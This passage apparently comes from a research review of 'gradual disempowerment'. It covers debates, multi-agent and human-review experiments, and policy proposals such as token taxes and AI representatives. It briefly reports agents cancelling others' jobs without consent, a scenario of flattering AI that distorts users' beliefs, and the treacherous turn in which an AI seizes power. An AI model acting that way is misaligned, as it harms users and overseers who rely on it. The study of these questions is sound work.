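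Greenblatt also worked out what happens if alignment is not yet solved. Suppose B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely, and the leader takes everything. B pauses for a month to work on alignment, which succeeds half the time. It wins only if it began more than a month ahead and the work succeeds:

chance that B wins = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of its original chance, but Greenblatt counts this as a failure to align AI and not as gradual disempowerment.

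He and Krueger disagree about whether keeping people in charge sets a team back once or continually. Suppose the teams start out equal and grow at the same rate, except that B gives up 10 percent of its resources to keep people in charge. If it does so once, it holds 47 percent of the total from then on. If it does so every year, its share falls to 26 percent after ten years and 4 percent after thirty. Researchers could look for this pattern now by comparing similar companies that do and don't require human approval of AI decisions, and checking whether any gap in their growth closes or keeps widening.

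Even without such a cost, people's values may make them unwilling to copy a strategy. In an example game from the online discussion of the assumption, player A values winning at 3, a win for player B at 2 and ruin for both at 0. B also values winning at 3 but thinks a win for A is no better than ruin. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both players. If A passes, B gets the same choice. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

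B would press, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can work this out in advance, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. Both players have the same button and the same odds, but A surrenders because it cares about avoiding ruin and B doesn't.

Copying a competitor also requires AI as good as the competitor's. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, points out that companies now rely on human brains, so one person can sometimes outsmart a large company. Once companies can buy better thinking, someone who uses a cheap model to sue one may face the most expensive model on the market. Kulveit says nobody has a clear theory of how such differences affect bargaining. His research group tried to study the question with experiments but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of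 money.

A small budget may be less of a handicap in culture. A commenter on Davidson's post recalls that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because hardly anyone equally witty was on its side. AI could make wit easy for any side to produce. If there is a limit to how entertained people can be, groups that favor human influence might produce equally engaging material with 1 percent of their opponents' budget, and audiences could choose on grounds other than entertainment.

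### Why good advice might not be enough

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that aligned AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that people could act together on their advice. Many people can see a world war coming, he says, and their efforts to prevent it can make it more likely. Everyone in a growing company can see it becoming more bureaucratic and still fail to stop it. Elsewhere he has said that his view depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might rush to make threats they could not take back.

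People may also never get the advice they need. Duvenaud expects governments to stop AI from helping citizens organize very effective protests, while keeping unrestricted systems for themselves. Kulveit imagines an AI telling a worried citizen that people are losing power and the government needs massive reform, but that it isn't allowed to help with that and can offer mental health tips instead.

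Davidson, arguing against his own position, describes how companies could restrict advice without any government order. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies sell it and avoid admitting this even to themselves. Eventually the companies' own staff have no honest adviser either. Such a preference is plausible, because Claude's users approved of conversations that could distort their beliefs. But AI has to be accurate where customers can check it, and Davidson thinks this honesty might carry over to subjects where they can't.

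This disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses the word roughly to mean that an AI does what its developer wants and approves. In that sense, an assistant that hides the truth from its user because its developer wants it to is aligned. He agrees that if the word meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment would depend on misalignment.

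The same question arises inside institutions. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution rather than the person at the top. Britain's tax office, for example, collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Davidson asks why the officials in charge wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. Another commenter objects that British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and a later revolution drove out James II, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one.

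Finally, people who follow the advice may lose out to competitors. Krueger argues that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that waits days for its people to think will not survive. Greenblatt answers that people don't need to approve every decision, as long as they sometimes ask whether they are losing control. They would still need to be able to act on the answer. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) lists two ways this could fail even if people can turn off every AI: shutting an AI down may mean giving up too much, and keeping a human veto may make an organization uncompetitive.

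Leaders might also understand the warning and not mind. Krueger suggests that some would happily be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI take over afterward. Each leader who accepts that deal puts pressure on the others. Those who would rather cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

Greenblatt's conclusion holds only if honest advice reaches at least some powerful people, they act on it, and acting on it does not steadily weaken them. For ordinary people to keep their influence as well, the powerful would have to share power or be unable to take it all. The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) needs only one of Greenblatt's three conditions to fail, but it has to fail for almost everyone in power, because a single well-advised group that kept control would prevent total disempowerment.

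### An experiment with one agent per person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether serving each person well is enough for a group. The researchers tested five AI models in 77 scenarios in which several people wanted more of something than was available. In some runs, one agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message one another. Lampinen works at Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work and whose models were among those tested.

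In the four kinds of scenario, researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs, programmers shared the machines that check code before a release, patients shared a full clinic calendar, and groups shared a food order or a booking. The experimenters usually ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5.

| What people shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
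|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight AI budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for checking code | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Group order or booking | One person's special request honored | About twice as often as with separate agents | About half as often as with the coordinator |

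The separate agents failed in several ways. In the budget scenarios, many never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead canceled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so the group could do better while some individuals were made worse off.

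In the group orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading their messages. Someone's special request was delivered to the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of completed runs, but that agent had seen it in only 47 to 67 percent. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents sometimes had all the facts and still didn't act. In 80 percent of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and the team missed the deadline, at least one agent had every fact about the urgency.

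Simple fixes worked well. With firmer booking instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams succeeded 95 percent of the time and beat the coordinator. Adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value did the same for Claude's budget teams of four and eight. In group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped, but making one agent responsible for checkout made little difference.

These results support the claim that a group can do badly even when each person has a capable agent and nobody is trying to take over. They give weaker support to the claim that aligned advice would fail. Nobody in the experiments asked an AI whether the arrangement was working, and most of the failures look like poor teamwork that better models or software might fix. Paliskara and colleagues also didn't test groups without AI, and people sometimes ignore messages too.

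Greenblatt could cite the fixes as support, since an adviser could have suggested any of them. But in each case the researchers had the authority to impose the fix on every agent. Paliskara and colleagues note that shared workspaces may have no leader or common rules. Similarly, nobody has the authority to make every country in an arms race read its messages first.

The study also measured how much groups achieved, but not who had influence. The coordinator, a single AI that decided whose work mattered most, usually did best. If sixteen departments of a real organization accepted that arrangement because it got more done, each would give up some control over its own priorities. A follow-up could let people choose between their own agents and a coordinator, and record how much performance they would sacrifice to keep control.

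### Whether losing influence would be bad

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection on 30 January 2025, in reply to Kulveit's announcement of the paper. He argues that a peaceful decline in human power could be good. He notes that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off as their class lost influence, and that most other people gained. People could likewise trade with AIs that have different goals, and live off their property as retirees do today. AIs may also have interests that matter morally. Barnett compares them to children, whom most parents want to grow up and pursue their own aims.

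Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if AIs earned more on their investments than people did. Suppose people start with 90 percent of all wealth and earn 5 percent a year, while AIs earn 7 percent, and both reinvest everything. After a century, people would be about 130 times richer, but their share would have fallen to 58 percent. After two centuries, it would be 17 percent. Turner thinks this could lead to AIs owning everything. Barnett could cite the same figures as evidence that people can prosper even as their share of wealth shrinks.

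An indicator of human influence would show how far humans' share had fallen, but not whether the fall was just. When women won the vote, men's share of the electorate fell from all of it to roughly half. Men lost a large amount of influence, and most people now think the change was just. Researchers who disagree completely about the moral standing of AI could therefore use the same data, provided nobody labels every fall as harm.

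Barnett's argument, however, rests partly on a factual assumption that the law would go on protecting people after they had lost most of their power, much as it protects one person today from everyone else combined. Turner doubts this, and asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have used laws to keep people out of their habitat. Researchers can study how often groups that lost power kept their legal protection, and for how long. If such groups usually lost it, the peaceful decline Barnett describes would be unlikely even if he is right about the value of AI.

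Duvenaud answers in Wiblin's interview that people don't have to settle the moral question now. They can still decide later to make room for AIs if they keep their influence, but if they lose it to competition, the future may belong to "locust-like" beings that value only growth. This is a good reason to avoid an irreversible loss, but it won't persuade someone who thinks AIs already deserve a share of the decision.

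### What would have to be observed

Davidson suggests putting off work on gradual disempowerment, because the problem will be easier to understand as it develops and people will have better AI to help them. Waiting may be sensible for designing remedies, but these are poor reasons to delay measurement, because even a very capable AI would need data from earlier years. To judge in 2035 whether voters were losing influence over a government agency, it would need to know how closely the agency followed their wishes in 2026, and by then it might be too late to find out.

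To make a separate field unnecessary, aligned AI would first have to give good advice about power. Researchers could test this by showing models the early records of little-known organizations and asking them to predict in which ones the members later lost control. They could also check whether the versions sold to the public answer questions about reclaiming power from a government or company as frankly as the versions those institutions use.

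People would then have to act on the advice when doing so meant giving something up. If AI advisers warned a hundred companies that their boards were losing control, most of the boards would need to take back some control. After several years, those companies would also need to be doing about as well as similar ones that had ignored the warning. If the companies that listened kept falling further behind, Krueger's view of competition would look right.

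Separate agents would also have to get better at working together without an outsider imposing rules. In Paliskara and colleagues' budget scenarios, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 47 percent of what their coordinator achieved, and teams of the weaker Sonnet 5 achieved 38 percent. If the objection is right, this share should approach 100 percent as models improve, including in scenarios where one user can gain by holding out against the rest. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of their scenarios so others can test each new generation of models.

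## Which interventions can be tried and tested

Paliskara and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without firmer booking instructions, so they could tell that the instructions helped their clinic agents. Proposals for preventing gradual disempowerment need similar tests, and researchers have begun to run them for a few. The most useful results so far are about the most familiar proposal, keeping a person involved in the decision.

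### Requiring people to take part

Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider setting a minimum for human membership in groups that make high-stakes decisions, such as those in government, the military and critical infrastructure. In a committee of five that decides by majority, reserving three seats for people would prevent AI members from deciding anything on their own. The rule targets the step in the 2025 argument where AI removes the need for people, because an institution that must have people's agreement still needs them even when AI could do the work. Legislatures could impose such minimums. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes guidance on AI risk in the United States, could include the makeup of decision-making groups among its measures.

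The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current American proposals for AI in government. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three forms of oversight, in which a person approves every decision, watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, or sets its goals and reviews its overall results. Someone who reviews only overall results will be late to notice harm to an individual. The work recommends a mixture of these forms, with a person approving each decision that is above a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

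A required reviewer protects people only if she corrects the AI when it is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. Marks on the exercise showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest that an algorithm had.

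When the initial grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had graded the work, and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had. Adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this error by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22 percent. The label made no significant difference when the initial grade was too high. In a benefits office, an overly harsh error is a wrongful refusal, so reviewers may be worst at catching the AI errors that hurt applicants.

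Reviewers can also have their own priorities. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which Italian and German professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one programmed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

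The wording of a review rule can also affect how many AI errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Requiring corrections made people more likely to accept wrong figures, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. An agency that makes officials justify every rejection of the AI's advice may therefore get fewer rejections, even when the advice is wrong.

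A benefits agency could test whether officials catch more AI errors when agreeing with the AI takes as much work as disagreeing. It would plant errors in AI recommendations and randomly assign officials to one of two rules. Under the first, an official writes a reason only when she rejects a recommendation. Under the second, she records her own decision and a reason before she sees the AI's recommendation. The agency would use invented cases to avoid harming real applicants, make half of the errors too harsh and half too lenient, and mix in sound recommendations.

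The trial could be small. Suppose officials catch 60 percent of the errors under the first rule, and the agency wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement to 75 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level:

errors needed per rule = 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

This calculation treats every error as an independent test. But some officials are more careful than others, so ten errors reviewed by one person are less informative than ten reviewed by ten people. If a tenth of the variation comes from differences between officials, the agency must multiply the number of errors by 1.9. It would then need about 283 errors per rule, or roughly 60 officials in all if each reviews ten errors.

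The trial should last for months, because people's attention changes with experience. Spatola found that systems that gave direct answers were associated with more reliance over time, and that this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. In an experiment with 181 recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) found that those with a better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with a worse one, because they put in less effort. But deference does not always grow. According to a study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and later drifted back.

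Agencies can look for rubber-stamping before any trial is run. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them. Time stamps would be enough to identify these approvals, though a slow approval doesn't prove that anyone read the file. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a 2026 conference paper, suggests other variables to test, including how heavily the system condenses each case and when officials see its advice. Its welfare decisions came from simulated officials, so its results still need to be tested with real ones. Bedard et al. (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, have registered a trial in which personnel and finance professionals review documents with planted errors.

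According to the 2025 paper, limits on AI are likely to be stopgaps because people will try to evade costly ones. Researchers can measure how much performance, if anything, an organization loses by keeping people involved. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive their cases from a manager or from an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers assigned separately, raised that share by about 4 points.

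In that office, keeping managers in charge of assignment improved results, so nobody had a reason to evade a rule requiring it. That could change with a better algorithm. If the agency repeated the experiment every year or two, it would find out when human participation began to worsen results and a rule would start to need enforcement. The experiment measured punctuality, so a follow-up would have to check whether managers or the algorithm chose cases that mattered more to the public.

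### Practicing without AI

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. This addresses the claim that nobody can reverse the loss of influence. Any tax office, court or hospital could begin with a drill in which staff handle a random sample of cases without AI and the organization records their time and errors. If a hundred cases take 40 hours this year and 60 hours in three years, returning to human decision-making would then require 50% more staff time per case than it would now.

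Drills also give people practice, much as AI outages preserve skill in Park and colleagues' model. An office that drills every month might recover easily while offices that never drill could not. Researchers could test this by assigning some offices monthly drills and others yearly ones, then giving them all the same surprise drill after two years. If the monthly group did much better, regular drills would be a remedy as well as a test.

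An office might pass the drill only because a few veterans remember how people did the work before AI, so the drill should record who handles each case. A drill also tests only one of the three obstacles to recovery that Boudreaux describes, the loss of skills. And an office that can work without AI may never choose to, especially if its competitors keep using it.

### Taxing AI use

A tax on AI could replace some of the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for more research on taxing tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Many AI companies already charge by the token. Under a 10 percent token tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the country where the customer lives, so countries with no AI industry would also benefit.

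The tax would apply only to final consumption. A student who spent $20 a month on a chatbot would pay $2, but a law firm that replaced its paralegals with a $50,000 AI service would pay nothing, because it uses the AI to produce legal services. Irwin and colleagues want to exempt business use so that the tax does not discourage investment. But one of their reasons for taxing automation is that the tax system now favors AI over workers, and a tax that exempts employers would do little to change that. An ordinary value-added tax would at least cover the AI's contribution when a client paid the law firm's bill.

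A token tax would be harder to enforce. The paper proposes that cloud companies, which run many of the models, check the token counts that AI companies report. If that failed, the government would charge an average rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort it would require the company to open its system to auditors. Nobody has yet solved how to do the first two, so for now only the audits, which are the most intrusive method, would work. Companies that run open models on their own hardware could avoid the tax altogether.

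Tax authorities might not need to count tokens if the tax is a percentage of each bill, which they could check against invoices, as they do for other sales taxes. Token counts matter for flat subscriptions and for a fixed charge per token. If AI becomes cheaper, a percentage tax raises less revenue for the same work, while a fixed charge raises the same amount. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation partly because the tax would not fall as models become more efficient, but that is true only of a fixed charge.

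Governments that tried this tax would also face pressure from abroad. The United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed digital services, many of which come from American companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together, as European Union members did with privacy and AI laws.

Even a tax that everyone paid might not preserve people's influence. The 2025 paper warns that redistribution makes people dependent on the state. Irwin and colleagues accept that a government living on AI revenue could lose its reason to look after citizens, and they want the law in place before that happens, but a later government could change it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money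 for it. The dividend became a major issue in the 2018 election for governor. Alaskans could fight over their payments because their votes still counted, and a dividend does not guarantee that votes will keep counting.

A government could test whether the tax would slow the replacement of workers if it covered businesses. It could recruit a few hundred firms, add a 10 percent surcharge to the AI bills of half of them, and return the money in equal lump sums. After a year, it would compare how much AI the two groups used, how many people they employed, and how many firms had switched to running AI on their own hardware. If the surcharge changed AI use but not hiring, the tax might be a good source of revenue but a poor way to protect jobs.

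### Keeping human work valuable

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want institutions to keep needing people for as long as possible. Their 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, is named after the resource curse of oil states. They want technology that reduces the danger of AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to put a few organizations in charge of AI. They also want to spread AI tools widely and strengthen democratic institutions.

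Drago and Laine have in mind tools that would complement workers, such as interfaces that let people direct AI quickly and closely, models that small businesses can train on their own knowledge, and ways for people to control and sell their data. Developers and investors could build these without a new law. Drago and Laine compare the human role to that of a chief executive, who matters to a company even if someone else is better at each part of the job. They also rely on Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, which gives people on the spot an advantage over central planners. The Peruvian managers who beat the algorithm are a small piece of evidence for this.

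Drago and Laine do not expect the advantage to last forever. They want to extend it so that more people have time to organize, gain a stake in the AI economy and vote for protections while employers still need their labor. They also warn that such tools may widen inequality by helping the most talented people more than others.

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) doubts that this would delay full automation by much. Companies already have huge incentives to make people more productive with AI, so extra effort would add little. Faster growth could also speed up AI development and bring full automation closer. Drago and Laine praise the coding tool Cursor for keeping programmers in charge, but Greenblatt says it does not help with these concerns. Coding tools have since moved toward agents that complete whole tasks,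 which fits his view better than theirs.

A company could compare two versions of the same AI system, one that does a task and then asks for approval, and one that leaves the important choices to the worker. It would randomly assign each team one version and track output, pay and staffing for two years. If teams with the second version kept more people at the same cost, the complementary design would have protected those jobs. The trial could not settle Greenblatt's objection, because any effect on the pace of AI development would reach both groups equally.

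Drago and Laine also want laws that ban AI from owning assets or serving as an executive or director. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, already requires directors to be natural persons. But a company would still comply if its human directors could not overrule its AI without badly hurting the business. The ban on ownership might matter more, because without it AI systems could accumulate wealth that no person controls.

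### Opening models to outside developers

Greenblatt's first choice is a rule requiring AI companies to let others customize their models. He wants this access to go well beyond written instructions and include fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behavior. Many organizations could then compete to offer the version that serves its users best, and no single developer would decide what advice everybody gets. He compares this to rules that separate telephone or power networks from the companies that sell services over them.

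AI companies could keep their models secret and still charge for access. Inspectors would check that the access was real, or trusted third parties would hold copies of the models and provide access. Companies could block uses such as making bioweapons, but could not use their terms of service to control much else. Greenblatt says he spent only about an hour and a half on these proposals, and many details remain open, including who would decide what counts as misuse.

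One commenter objected that AI companies have power because they earn the profits and have better models than the public has, and that fine-tuning changes neither. Another replied that competition among customized versions could lower prices and take some of the profit. Greenblatt separately suggests that companies release models more often to narrow the gap between public and internal models.

The commenters also disagreed about whether fine-tuning is needed to make an AI serve one person. Some thought a general model with the right information would do just as well, while a supporter of user-aligned AI expected written instructions to fall short. Researchers can test this without a new law, because anyone can already fine-tune a model whose weights are public. A tenants' association could fine-tune one copy to advise renters and write the best instructions it can for an unmodified copy.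 Housing lawyers would then rate both models' advice on real disputes without knowing which model gave it.

If the fine-tuned model scored about the same as the model without the extra training, a law requiring access to fine-tuning would be hard to justify on these grounds. If the fine-tuned model did better, researchers would still need to check whether the extra training had weakened its safeguards, because the law would give the same access to people with worse intentions.

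### An AI representative for everyone

An AI representative advises, bargains or acts for one person. Greenblatt argues for aligned advisers, and he thinks most of the problem would go away if everyone had a competitive one early enough. Companies could sell these representatives, or a government could provide them.

Kulveit thinks AI representatives would help, but not enough, because governments and companies could run stronger ones, and far more of them. A corporation's AIs can also share information and follow one strategy, while private citizens' AIs serve people who want different things. He concludes that people would also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

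Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an early test of what happens when some people are represented by weaker AI agents than others. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents did all the bargaining. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two parallel versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

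People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it but $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so people could not use them to make up for a weaker model.

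The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced, compared with 4.05 for deals by Opus agents. Of 28 people who had Opus in one version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to find out whether representatives protect people.

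The experiment supports Kulveit's claim that weaker representatives lose, but the losses were modest. The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings, and none faced a corporation with a thousand times their computing budget. Researchers could get closer to his question by having AI agents negotiate rents. If a tenant will pay up to $1,500 and a landlord will accept as little as $1,100, they have $400 to divide, and a rent of $1,300 splits it evenly. The researchers would give the landlord's agent 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the computing budget of the tenant's agent and record the tenant's share of the $400.

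If the tenant's share leveled off at, say, 40 percent, a guaranteed minimum standard of representation could protect people reasonably well. If it kept falling toward zero, Kulveit would be right that weak representatives are not enough. Another version could test whether acting together makes up for individual weakness by letting twenty tenants pool their budgets and share one agent.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised a more basic objection that no bargaining experiment can resolve. If robots can do everything a worker does, her representative has little to bargain with, however clever it is. The commenter also expected governments to take over any public system that provided representatives, perhaps by requiring loyalty to the law and then rewriting the law. Another commenter replied that those in power are many competing groups, some of which would defend the system. Both arguments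 suggest that representatives would help most if people got them while they still had jobs, savings and votes to bargain with.

### Teaching people to resist

Training users is the cheapest proposal, and schools, employers and AI companies could all offer it. It targets the distorted judgment that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) bases its approach on inoculation theory, a psychological account from the 1960s, which holds that people who practice answering a weakened form of a misleading argument are better at resisting the full version later.

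In Komissarov's courses, students use AI on progressively riskier tasks and learn to decide whether to accept an answer, check it or consult an expert. He expects them to learn more from being fooled than from a lecture. One student let AI design an entire application, which failed in a live demonstration. Afterward, the student used AI for individual functions but designed the structure and wrote the tests without it. The course had 57 students and no comparison group, and Komissarov says his observations cannot show that the method works.

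Related experiments give mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93 percent of warned participants later said they had noticed errors in an AI's advice, compared with about 82 percent of the others. The study reports that the warning also reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted. But *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not reduce over-reliance. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were already skeptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, but this does not show that a course can teach useful skepticism.

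If the method works, it could reach many people. Researchers have tested it against online misinformation with 90-second YouTube advertisements, which reached about 5.4 million people at roughly 5 cents a view. At that price, reaching 100 million people would cost $5 million. Such effects weaken after about 13 days without a reminder, so a campaign would have to repeat its message.

Komissarov says his method needs a trial that randomly assigns people to an exercise in which AI misleads them, a lecture on the same dangers, or no training, and then follows their real use of AI. The follow-up should last at least three months, include good advice as well as bad, and cover relationships and other personal matters, where distortion was most common among Claude's users. Komissarov admits that his lessons do little about emotional attachment to AI.

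Training people can't help much when the pressure to rely on AI comes from an institution. An employee who knows when to distrust an AI may still have to follow it to meet her quota.

### What to start first

The table orders the proposals by how soon each could produce a first useful result. The times are rough estimates, and the last column is a separate judgment about how much each proposal could do to preserve people's influence.

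| Proposal | Time to a first useful result | How much it could help if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Better rules for human review | 3 to 6 months | Moderately: it would catch AI errors, but not decisions that are harmful by design |
| User training | 3 to 6 months | A little: it protects individual judgment but leaves institutions as they are |
| AI representatives | 6 to 12 months | A lot, if weak ones keep a fair share and people get them early |
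| Outside access to fine-tuning | 6 to 12 months | Moderately: it would weaken developers' control over advice, but not their lead in AI |
| Taxes on AI use | 1 to 2 years | Moderately: it would replace lost revenue, but people would need political power to keep the benefits |
| Practice without AI | 2 to 3 years | A lot, if institutions would really use the ability to go back |
| Technology that keeps human work valuable | 2 to 5 years | A lot, but probably only for a time |

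The slow trials should start first. A drill in 2029 can measure how much skill an office has lost only if someone ran the same drill while its staff could still do the work unaided, and staff in some offices may already be unable to. The experiments on review rules, training and bargaining can begin at almost any time, and researchers will have to repeat them anyway as AI models change.

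## Whether the work is accumulating

The main worry about gradual disempowerment as a field is that even if researchers run these trials, others will never use the results. In its strongest form, the complaint is that each team cites the 2025 paper to explain why its own subject matters, then invents new definitions and variables. Researchers could publish this way for ten years and learn little beyond what they knew in January 2025.

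The phrase "gradual disempowerment" has spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions the "value in understanding gradual disempowerment dynamics", and one of the 272 experts polled for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the term. The Decoder's *Study warns* introduced the 2025 paper as "a new study", though the paper contains no data, and by October 2026 CBS News was explaining the scenario to a general audience. These mentions are evidence of attention, which could grow much further without researchers learning anything.

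In an online discussion, someone asked how much work should go to gradual disempowerment and how much to the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power. Duvenaud, one of the people closest to the idea of gradual disempowerment, replied that work on the treacherous turn was still underfunded and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". A shovel-ready project is one that a team could start as soon as it had funding.

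In its profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours calls the state of knowledge "relatively limited" and suggests that policy careers will matter once researchers understand the threat and its possible solutions better. 80,000 Hours also labels the profile "exploratory", which describes how deeply it has looked into the subject rather than the state of the field.

After the first workshop on the subject, in July 2025, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI" (*David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He added in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that the best plan still seemed to be asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. He worried that the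 workshop would mislead people into thinking experts had the problem under control.

### The people and the money

The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague, which Kulveit co-founded, led the work on the 2025 paper and is the closest thing the subject has to an institutional home. ACS has advertised for a full-time Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow, along with other research posts, on contracts of one to two years. Pay across all the posts ranges from $80,000 to $300,000. Few if any other jobs have the phrase in their title. Most people who work on the problem seem to do so alongside other work. Duvenaud, for example, is a professor in Toronto, and Turan runs Metaculus.

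Nobody appears to have published a total for the field's funding or staff. The known money comes from many places:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund was among the early backers of ACS.
- The Schwartz Reisman Institute, at the University of Toronto, supported the first workshop.
- *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* had support from Canada's natural sciences research council and from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.
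- Anthropic's fellowship program supported the experiment with one AI agent per person.

RAND and Anthropic have also assigned their own researchers to related questions. The funding amounts are mostly unknown, but at least one good project has been underfunded. Kulveit's group had to abandon most of its bargaining experiments as a result.

Anthropic's role is awkward because the largest dataset on situational disempowerment consists of conversations with its own product, and outsiders can study such conversations only with its permission. Another team can reuse the labels from the Claude study but can't check the original ratings.

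Most new researchers arrive through mentorship programs. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, lists Kulveit as a mentor. Four of the 2025 paper's six authors advised GideonF, whose project on AI systems that people can still shut down came out of the program in July 2025. Placements like these suit an essay or a first model, but a survey that returns to the same workers every year needs a researcher who will still be employed in year three.

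There have also been at least four workshops. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organized the first, in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, according to Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025). The call for it, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed five questions. One was whether aligning individual AIs with individual people could be enough to solve global coordination problems, and the one-agent-per-person experiment has since tested a small version of that. Another, which remains open, was what evidence we could use to determine which trajectory we are on.

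The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, and the organizers announced a third for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. Separately, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning meeting, hosted a Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop in 2026 and listed Been Kim as an invited speaker (ICLR, 2026).

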